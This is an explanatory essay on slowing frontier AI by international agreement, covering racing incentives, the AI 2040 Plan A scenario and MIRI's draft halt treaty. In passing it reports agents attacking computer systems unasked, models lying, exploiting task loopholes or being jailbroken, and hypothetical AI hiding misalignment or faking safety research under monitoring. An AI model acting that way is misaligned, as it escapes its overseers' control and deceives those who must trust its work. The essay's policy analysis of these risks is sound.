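# Slowing advanced AI by agreement: whether it can avoid catastrophe, and how it compares with waiting for a disaster

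## What a slowdown is, and what it means for disaster to come first

A slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberately making the most capable AI systems improve more slowly while development continues. During 2026, many employees and some heads of the leading AI companies, along with a number of legislators and campaigners, asked for a slowdown, the means to impose one, or something stricter. They want safety research and public institutions to catch up with the technology. Opponents expect a slowdown to fail or to give the lead to whoever refuses to take part. Others think this disagreement is somewhat irrelevant because governments will act only after AI has done some large and visible harm. The two main questions are therefore whether an agreement is likely to come before such a harm, and how much safer the world would be if it did.

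### The technology and its pace

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these systems using very large amounts of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. Engineers measure compute in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers train a model on data and then find out how it behaves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This makes it hard to achieve alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher argue that the field has little or no understanding of how these systems work and no robust way to steer them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that regards extinction as the likely result of the present course.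 They most fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Superintelligence might arrive quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster. People use the term in a strict and a loose sense, and some apparent disagreements come only from this difference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He meant AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which is a matter of degree, so his statement is compatible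 with the earlier one.

By late 2026 there were measurements of that degree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider overall range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's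 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded at 35% of research tasks of four to eight human hours in October, up from 13% in March. Humans remain central to the work at both companies. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's internal data that AI handles messy real research far less well than the best-known forecasts imply, and METR concedes that its own estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Amodei's two reasons for calling for a slower pace this year are the acceleration and an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

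The speed of AI development matters mostly because making AI safer takes calendar time. Researchers have to experiment on a model, find out what goes wrong and try to fix it. If the pace of progress doubles, then by the end of a year-long safety project, models will have advanced as much as they would have in two years at the old pace. Outside reviews can fall behind in the same way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. By the time METR published the review on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training two further unreleased models, going by the dates in The Indian Express.

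Legislatures are slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complained that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. AI may speed up some safety research enough for it to keep pace, but it is much harder to believe that AI will do the same for a treaty negotiation. METR saw no convincing evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would slow AI progress within twelve months, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), though METR changed its view of the bottlenecks during the assessment and warned that it may have missed some.

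### Slowdown, pause and halt

People who want AI to advance more slowly favor different measures. In a slowdown, development continues at a lower speed. A pause stops it at a given capability level, for a limited time or until some condition holds. A halt is an open-ended, worldwide stop to the development of more capable frontier AI.

Amodei wants a slowdown but rejects stricter measures. He writes in his September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. Barnett and Scher want a halt that lasts until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophe, which they think could take decades of research. That condition makes their halt look like a pause, but it is open-ended in practice because it has no end date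 and nobody knows how to meet the condition. A bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill is hard to class as either a slowdown or a halt, because it would forbid a level of capability but could leave work below that level alone, and a US law would not stop work worldwide.

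Being able to slow AI development is different from slowing it. Barnett and Scher call the legal, technical and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand an "Off Switch", and they argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want one built. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies similarly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that the world has the option to gain time. They did not ask for the slowdown itself.

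Finally, one company may restrain itself, or restraint may be coordinated, meaning that it binds several rival developers or states at once. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of training of its next model by at least six weeks, which left every competitor free to carry on. A national law would coordinate the companies under it, but only an agreement between states would also restrain other countries.

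### Why rivals who want a slower pace may still race

Many people inside the companies want more time, but they say in *Pacing the Frontier* that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if everyone slows, but whoever pauses alone risks falling behind.

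A payoff table for two developers, A and B, shows the mechanism. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3 each. This can happen even if neither is reckless or stupid. Knowing that a developer would prefer a world with a slower pace therefore tells us very little about what that developer will do.

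An agreement can remove the incentive to race. Suppose the two developers agree to slow down, and one that cheats is caught with probability *d* and loses *s* if caught. The expected payoff from racing then falls by *d* × *s*. In this table racing beats slowing by exactly 1 in either column, so each developer does better by keeping the agreement once *d* × *s* exceeds 1. The lower the chance of detection, the larger the penalty must be, and if that chance is close to zero, no realistic penalty is large enough. This is why so much of the dispute about slowdowns is about verification.

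Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what one thinks the winner gets. Someone who expects a lone racer to lose control of what it builds should lower the payoff for racing alone, say from 4 to 2. A then does better to slow if B slows (3 against 2), but still does better to race if B races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both slowing and both racing are stable, and the players mainly need assurance about each other, with punishment much less important. Governments that came to believe in the danger would therefore find an agreement easier to keep, as well as more attractive to sign. The table simplifies the real race, which has more than two participants, who move repeatedly and disagree about the payoffs. For example, a company that believes it can build the technology safely will keep the payoff for racing alone at 4, though its critics would lower it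 to 2.

### Disaster and catastrophe

A disaster is a large harm from which the world can recover, such as an attack or accident with mass casualties. A catastrophe is human extinction, the death of a large share of humanity, or a permanent loss of human control. After a disaster, governments can still investigate, legislate and sign treaties, so it makes sense to ask whether a disaster would bring about a slowdown. A catastrophe may leave nobody able to slow AI development.

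A warning shot is an event that reveals a danger of AI and can be recovered from, whether or not it does great harm. The July incident was a warning shot but not a disaster, as Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be a disaster. An AI disaster could also happen without being a warning shot, for example if a terrorist used AI to help make a pathogen that caused an epidemic, and no investigator ever discovered that AI was involved.

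Barnett and Scher list four routes to the worst outcomes: loss of control over AI, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and the lock-in of harmful conditions such as a stable global dictatorship. A dictatorship run by humans falls outside the definition of catastrophe just given. Anyone who would include it would need to raise the chances of catastrophe, perhaps by different amounts for different courses of events, because somebody could abuse powers strong enough to stop AI development everywhere.

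### Four paths and the total risk

Over a fixed period, such as the next twenty years, there are four possibilities for whether a binding coordinated slowdown or an AI disaster comes first.

1. The slowdown comes before any disaster. (A disaster may still follow later.)
2. A disaster comes first, and a slowdown follows.
3. A disaster comes first, and no slowdown follows.
4. Neither comes.

The fourth path includes both worlds in which AI goes well without any agreement and worlds in which the first great harm from AI is the catastrophe itself, with no earlier disaster to prompt anyone to act.

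Every possible future falls on exactly one path, so the total risk of catastrophe is a sum. Write *p* for the probability of a path and *c* for the chance of catastrophe on it:

Total risk = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + *p*₃*c*₃ + *p*₄*c*₄

Here is the sum with invented numbers, which are nobody's forecast.

| Path | Probability | Chance of catastrophe on it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slowdown before disaster | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
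| 2. Disaster, then slowdown | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3. Disaster, then no slowdown | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| 4. Neither | 35% | 20% | 7.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 16.5% |

The comparison needs both the probability of each path and the chance of catastrophe on that path. A slowdown before any disaster may be the safest path, but that matters little if its probability is 1%. Waiting for a disaster may be unwise even if a disaster is the most likely trigger for a slowdown, because a disaster may not lead to one. With the numbers above, the chance of catastrophe given that disaster comes first is (2.5 + 6.0) / 45, or about 19%, nearly four times the chance on path 1.

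The value of an early agreement also depends on what would have happened without it. Moving ten percentage points of probability to path 1 lowers the total risk by 2.5 points if they come from path 3, by 1.5 points if they come from path 4, and by only 0.5 points if they come from path 2, where the world would have slowed down anyway. Under some estimates, the agreement can do harm. A critic who expects a slowdown to give the lead to a covert project (secret development by a party that has agreed to limits) may put *c*₁ at 25%, in which case every point moved from path 4 to path 1 raises the total risk.

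The total counts only catastrophes, so it leaves out the people who die in the disasters on paths 2 and 3. Those deaths are a strong reason to prefer path 1 to path 2 even if *c*₁ and *c*₂ were equal. Also, *c*₁ is the chance of catastrophe in worlds where an early slowdown happens, so it reflects more than the effect of slowing down. A world in which Washington and Beijing manage to agree before anything terrible has happened is probably better governed in other respects, and would have been somewhat safer even without the agreement.

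## A verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China

The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, writes detailed stories about how AI might develop. Its first, *AI 2027* (April 2025), forecasts that AI companies will fully automate AI research during 2027 and that superintelligence will follow within the year. The story then splits into a race ending, in which humans lose control, and a slowdown ending, in which they keep it. In the slowdown ending, the leading American company discovers that its best system is working against it, shuts that system down, returns to older models it can control, and rebuilds from them within months.

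Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this ending a "hail mary pass" because it shows that a good outcome is possible in theory without giving anyone a strategy. The ending needs a lot of luck, because someone has to notice the danger at the right moment, the company's lead over China has to outlast the delay, and a small team has to solve within months a problem that the field has not solved in years. Its authors seem to have moved towards the same view. Hamamoto (2026) writes in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the project's next scenario, that they now consider the plan that leads into this ending better than racing but still bad, because a few months is too little time for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

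The AI Futures Project published that next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes the course its six authors would choose, which they call Plan A. They stress that it is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". More exactly, they recommend the agreement and predict what would follow from it. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policy proposals look unworkable once somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. The drawback is that readers cannot always tell which parts are hopes and which are forecasts. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the drafts, made this complaint in *Selective Optimism*. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones.

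### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

According to the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if Washington and Beijing did not act. In the scenario's racing branch, it arrives slightly later, in early 2031. AI takes over coding in early 2030 and makes AI software research five times as fast as it is today. By late 2030, that research is at least 250 times as fast. Not everyone who worked on the scenario expects these dates. When the project began, Larsen put roughly even odds on full automation of AI research by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the organisation, expects things to go somewhat faster.

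In the story, AI dominates the US election of 2028. The next president proposes a joint regime to China in 2029, and China accepts. The first measures are crude because they have to work quickly. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other until each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. All new training stops during this period. Companies can still run existing models for customers, while devices in the data centres check that nobody is training new ones. By the end of 2029, most other countries have joined the agreement, which is called the Consortium.

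Research restarts in 2030 under a capability limit, which both governments raise at the same time and at the same rate. Scott Alexander (2026) describes this arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (he wrote some of the scenario's text, but speaks there only for himself). The same companies as before train and sell the models, but in monitored data centres. To build a more capable system, developers need a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. Neither country falls behind by being careful, because the other can't move ahead undetected.

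The ceiling stops rising in 2035, when AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field. The plan stops at this level because such systems could do a great deal of research, but people could still confine and monitor unproven ones. Alexander does not think the same precautions would hold a superintelligence. Pausing late also addresses an objection from the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who asked what anyone could have learned about the safety of 2026's models by pausing in 2023. Larsen replied that the plan is to scale quickly to expert level and only then pause. Researchers would then have extra years to study systems close to the dangerous ones, with a very large workforce to help.

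Most of that workforce is the AI systems themselves, and a misaligned system could fake its alignment research. Alexander calls this a bootstraps problem. People therefore start by using whatever work they can get from the systems under guard to make them trustworthy enough to do honest research. Vast numbers of the systems then work on alignment itself. In the best case, the systems replace today's trained models with a more mathematical kind of AI that researchers can prove things about. Over the same years, humans argue about which values the systems should have and how far they should obey governments.

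In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo explained why he thinks this needs years. A clever system that ends up misaligned may realise this and hide it until it no longer needs to, so developers can't just test for the worst failures and patch them. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that the work would take only a few years with a billion human-level AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. This assumes that the AI researchers are already aligned and not deceiving anybody, which is a large part of what the decade is supposed to achieve.

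In 2040 regulators loosen their requirements and careful progress toward superintelligence begins. By then people have handed so many institutions to AI that they could no longer shut it all down. In Alexander's account, aligned AI systems get the final say over a few critical powers, such as nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use them in a coup, while human leaders continue to make ordinary policy. He adds that progress toward superintelligence begins so soon after the handover only for the sake of the story, and that he would give the systems until 2100 if they asked for that time to be sure.

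### The four principles

The authors organise the agreement around four principles, each with its own danger in mind.

A slowdown guards against loss of control by giving people time to learn how to tell whether a very capable AI is trustworthy and how to regulate a superintelligence. Nobody yet knows how to do either, and learning will take years. The Consortium therefore forbids runaway recursive self-improvement and slows progress whenever it lacks high confidence in safety.

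Under total research transparency, companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. Today a company can cut corners without outsiders noticing. It could also train a widely used AI to be secretly loyal to its chief executive or to a president. Publishing the research makes both much harder and lets safety researchers everywhere learn from one another's work.

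The authors also want to spread AI widely, because they fear that a few chief executives or one president would otherwise control all the most capable systems. Kokotajlo expects the first two principles to produce most of this spread. If the frontier advances slowly and its methods are public, dozens of companies in many countries can catch up.

The last principle, keeping progress reversible, addresses a danger that the other three create. Chips keep accumulating while the agreement holds, and if it failed, Kokotajlo thinks developers could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. This is an overhang, a stock of compute or knowledge that builds up during a slowdown and speeds up progress once it ends. The Consortium therefore favours bigger data centres over better algorithms, because a government can shut down a data centre but can't withdraw a published algorithm.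 China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them. If the deal collapses, the owner destroys its data centres to prevent their seizure, which eliminates the compute built under the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that a defector could still gain a large lead almost immediately by using the banned software techniques, a weakness that matters for how long any agreement would last.

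### Why China might agree

The scenario assumes a wise American president but requires every other government to follow its own interests, so China needs reasons to agree to a slowdown. In 2029 Beijing shares many of Washington's worries, including lost jobs, social unrest and AI that nobody controls. It is also losing the AI race and fears what the United States might do with superintelligence. A tie that both sides can enforce is therefore an improvement for China. China also doesn't have to trust American promises, because its inspectors can check whether the United States is complying.

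The United States would give up a lead by agreeing, so its reasons for doing so need more explanation. Kokotajlo argues that the lead is less valuable than it looks. He thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on its owner, which nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do. In his view, a president might also be able to use superintelligence to become dictator at home, which a nuclear arsenal doesn't make possible. Kokotajlo compares the deal to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, when officials of the two hostile governments coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project.

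A blog post called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* disputes the part of this argument about China. Its author puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and is unsure whether it will grow or shrink. China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. He doubts that such a confident country would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it may not expect. One of the scenario's authors conceded in reply that the argument for a deal is much weaker if China catches up, or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he wrote that America would have more reason to want a deal in that case.

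This reply is correct but incomplete, because both governments must want a deal at the same time. A wide American lead makes China keen and the United States reluctant, and a narrow lead does the opposite. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that open algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but are also the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. The scenario's compromise gives the United States 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. The two countries' best systems would be equally capable, but the United States could run more of them. Some of the critics Mowshowitz cites think China would accept equality but never a treaty that locks in its inferiority. If they are right, China would reject these terms.

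Mowshowitz answers that many agreements looked impossible until they were signed, and that parties usually find a way to make a deal when the gains are large. But the people signing have to see those gains. Both governments can become keener on a deal at once if they share the belief that the winner of the race may lose control of what it builds, as in the stag hunt described earlier. A change in the size of the gap can't have that effect. Plan A depends on both governments holding that belief by 2029.

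The AI Futures Project has since become less firm about the order of events. *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that it may be better to begin with American regulation and extend it abroad afterwards. Kokotajlo reasons that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the American companies slows both countries.

### Fast growth under a slowdown

Plan A slows how quickly the best AI becomes more capable, but does much less to limit how many copies of it people run. By the mid-2030s the world has AI workers that match the best humans, cost less, work faster and double in number once or twice a year, along with robots to do physical work. AI and robots do about 20% of all labour by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. The American economy grows by roughly 50% in 2032, compared with the usual 3%.

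At that speed governments have to limit growth too. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, America has gained on China by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine, and could crush it. The countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them can monitor, and cap it at one doubling a year. Each American adult receives a share of the fees on compute and robots, and this share rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. Rodriguez and Cox write that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, while Hamamoto, working from a later revision, writes that the employment rate falls to 17% in 2038.

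These are the least believable numbers in the scenario. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in a single year. The authors say they are unsure of the figures and confident only that AI will transform the economy. Mowshowitz thinks the recommendation would hold even with much slower growth. That seems right for safety, since the argument for pausing at expert level doesn't depend on a million-dollar dividend. Slower growth would even help a little, because less compute would accumulate. But it would weaken the political case. Alexander tells people who want faster progress that this slowdown would cure cancer by 2035 and give them triple-digit growth. If growth were ordinary, a government would have much less to offer them in return for the inspections and limits.

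### Who decides, and who is watched

The scenario describes in detail how countries would inspect each other but says very little about how they would settle a disagreement. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but the Americans are alarmed because a safety case describes a system as it was before release and would no longer hold if the system gained new abilities later. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, the Consortium bans a practice when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, think it is unsafe.

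*Is it Actually a Deal?* regards this as half an agreement. Countries usually sign treaties to replace raw bargaining with rules, as they did with the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure. The paper expects that no government would let its rival wreck a growing part of its economy without knowing what steps would come first. A scenario author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that even a loose deal would improve on the present, and that he would welcome a better design. Both can be right, because a loose agreement might work better than none between two governments that already want it, but still give a wary government a good reason never to sign.

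Critics also commonly object to Plan A on privacy grounds. One reads it as giving governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI. Companies could guarantee that they keep no user data, but the guarantee could cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide (the H100 is a common AI chip), or one millionth of the permitted total of around 100 billion. Plan A would also ban advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Ramez Naam grants that the plan is meant to avoid authoritarianism, but calls its actual proposals profoundly authoritarian.

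The authors reply that every rival plan except a full halt would be worse, because fewer companies and countries would control AI and the public would see less of what they do. They add that Plan A would still work tolerably without the open-weights ban and with much more private use. Alexander rejects the charge as it applies to chips in a separate essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The reply makes the worst provisions look optional, but it doesn't answer the critic's most specific point. Each country keeps the limits on training because it would otherwise lose its data centres, but a government that quietly dropped its promise of privacy would face no comparable penalty.

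### Five plans, and the reasons for not going slower

At the decision point in 2029 the authors compare five courses that the United States could take:

- Plan A: agree on a verified slowdown with China, with open research.
- Plan B: sabotage China's AI programme and spend the extra lead on safety.
- Plan C: let the leading American company use up some of its lead on safety.
- Plan D: race at almost full speed, with a small share of resources for safety.
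- Plan S: shut frontier development down worldwide for an indefinite period.

The authors consider Plan D the most likely. One of them, Eli Lifland, compares the plans in a supplement. He says he has little confidence in the exact figures but stands by the conclusion that Plan A is substantially better than B, C and D. Under Plan D, he expects about one year between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over, and some 200 researcher-years of safety work. Under Plan A, he expects about six years and a million researcher-years.

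Although more time is valuable, the team does not propose a longer slowdown, mainly because it expects the agreement to break down eventually. Alexander's precedent is the START and New START treaties on nuclear arms, which held for decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine. The possibility of a secret project running on hidden chips also limits how long the slowdown can last, although the team calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once someone can train a dangerous system on the sort of hardware a university owns, inspectors will no longer be able to find everyone who might do it. The team's particular objection to Plan S is that researchers would learn less about alignment while capabilities stood still, so the delay would have produced less safety progress by the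 time the race resumed. Alexander adds, outside the main text, that each further year of waiting leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that good AI might reduce, and that at some point these outweigh the falling risk from AI itself.

Most of these reasons concern how long a slowdown can last rather than how long alignment takes. The authors have in effect estimated the time available and planned to use it well. Plan A allows the pause to continue for as long as necessary, but if alignment turns out to need thirty years, the authors' own arguments imply that the deal would probably fail first. Kokotajlo thinks people would probably solve the problem if they carried out Plan A really well, but he expects that in reality they will not solve it in time.

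Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he thinks the research is its weak point. He expects that humans working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people who had spent ten years preparing to build it would be unlikely to listen. He can imagine the evidence from Plan A persuading world leaders to switch to Plan S if humanity were especially competent and lucky.

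## A worldwide halt until superintelligence is understood

Plan A ends with superintelligence in 2040. Supporters of a halt would set no date, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe or how long it would take to find out. Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing it. According to Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a declaration from March 2026 that repeated both conditions.

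The condition about the public means that even a safe superintelligence would need public consent. The statement doesn't say who would judge whether the conditions hold, or exactly what governments would forbid in the meantime. A month later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed what to forbid. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains the text of a treaty that could last for decades.

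### Why stop instead of slowing down

Nobody can read the hundreds of billions of numbers inside a trained model well enough to explain why it made a particular choice or predict how it would act in unfamiliar conditions. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have failed at much easier tasks than aligning a superintelligence. Despite developers' efforts, users can trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake.

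These failures show that present training methods are unreliable, but not that a solution would take decades. Supporters of a halt argue that this uncertainty is a reason to stop. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. By this argument, a halt makes sense even if alignment will probably succeed.

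The objection to Plan A, with its safety cases and slowly rising limit, is that the supervisors wouldn't know what to look for. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a limit that rises in steps could pass the dangerous level unnoticed. Regulators also know no more than the companies do about how to align a superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026), compares a slower pace to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff.

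Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, goes too far in claiming that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They plan for a longer one because five years might not be enough, and leaders could still end a long halt early if alignment turned out to be easy.

How far to trust supervised progress also depends on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is by default. Barnett and Scher expect humans to lose control if anyone builds it soon. Plan A puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–30%, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

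### Four courses compared

In a May 2025 report, Barnett and Scher compare an "off switch" that leads to a halt with three other courses. One is a US national project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development everywhere. The government would have to keep its lead, keep its models away from terrorists, avoid war with frightened rivals, align the AI, and stop anyone at home from using it to seize power. Barnett and Scher think several of these tasks are so hard that attempting the project would be unacceptably dangerous.

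Light-touch regulation leaves development to private companies, roughly as at present. This seems unlikely to last, because governments will want control over something so important to their armies and economies. Companies will probably also release very capable models openly. Biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against, so building defences faster, as some people hope to do, may not be enough.

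Under mutual threats of sabotage, countries hold back because rivals would otherwise wreck their AI projects. This requires an odd level of security, strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see one another's progress and disrupt it. The risk ratings they give are:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
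| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher prefer the halt because it is the only course they rate as low risk for loss of control, and they rate it no worse than the others on anything else. But the ratings are their own judgement, and both work for an institute that wants a halt. The ratings also assume that the world manages to follow each course. In terms of the sum given earlier, they cover *c*, the chance of catastrophe on a path, but not *p*, the chance of getting onto it. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of bringing about a halt separately, as a drawback. They also admit that a halt is not a complete strategy, since somebody must eventually decide how to resume AI development.

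### The draft agreement

Article I of the MIRI draft forbids members from building superintelligence or doing anything that materially advances its development, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Any unauthorised training above the draft's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent.

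The United States and China must both join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the two countries alone might last a couple of years before somebody else did. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else by offering access to chips to those who join and imposing sanctions on some who refuse. Under Article III the two countries form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections.

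Article IV limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model from before the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is below the amount of computation companies had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by then. People could keep using these models but couldn't improve them much. For a training run that needs approval, an American and a Chinese inspector must both agree in writing at the site, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The proposal limits computation as a substitute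 for limiting what models can do, which nobody can measure in advance.

Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country must register all such clusters and gather them in declared sites. The owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Training on 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a prohibited run on unregistered machines would be impractically slow. Article VI requires countries to track new chips from the factory and by default bars selling them to non-members. Article VII puts inspectors and monitoring devices in the declared sites, and operators must switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

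Article VIII restricts research into more powerful or cheaper training methods, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Article IX requires national agencies to penalise violations and allows inspectors to interview researchers and track where they work. The authors think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical.

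Article X protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum, and allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. But the Executive Council must approve each of these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies, on whistleblowers and on the inspectors already at declared sites. Article XI gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's complaint and five days to explain itself. Article XII permits force against a violator as a last resort.

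Existing chatbots would stay available. Companies could also build AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, and could get permission for larger training runs if the technical body judged them safe. Restrictions on general AI might end once alignment researchers had spent years solving problems, experts agreed on methods for superintelligence, controls on misuse were strong, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. These conditions set a higher scientific bar than the Statement on Superintelligence does, but they don't include public consent.

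Others who want a ban would allow more development. Miotti says ControlAI's draft bill for Congress would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue for defence and competitiveness. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Sanders's bill for a permanent ban would also create a federal department to police the industry. It is easier to win support for such bans than for the MIRI draft, but a ban on superintelligence itself requires some way to tell when developers are getting close to it. The MIRI researchers set their limits so low because they think nobody can tell when that is happening.

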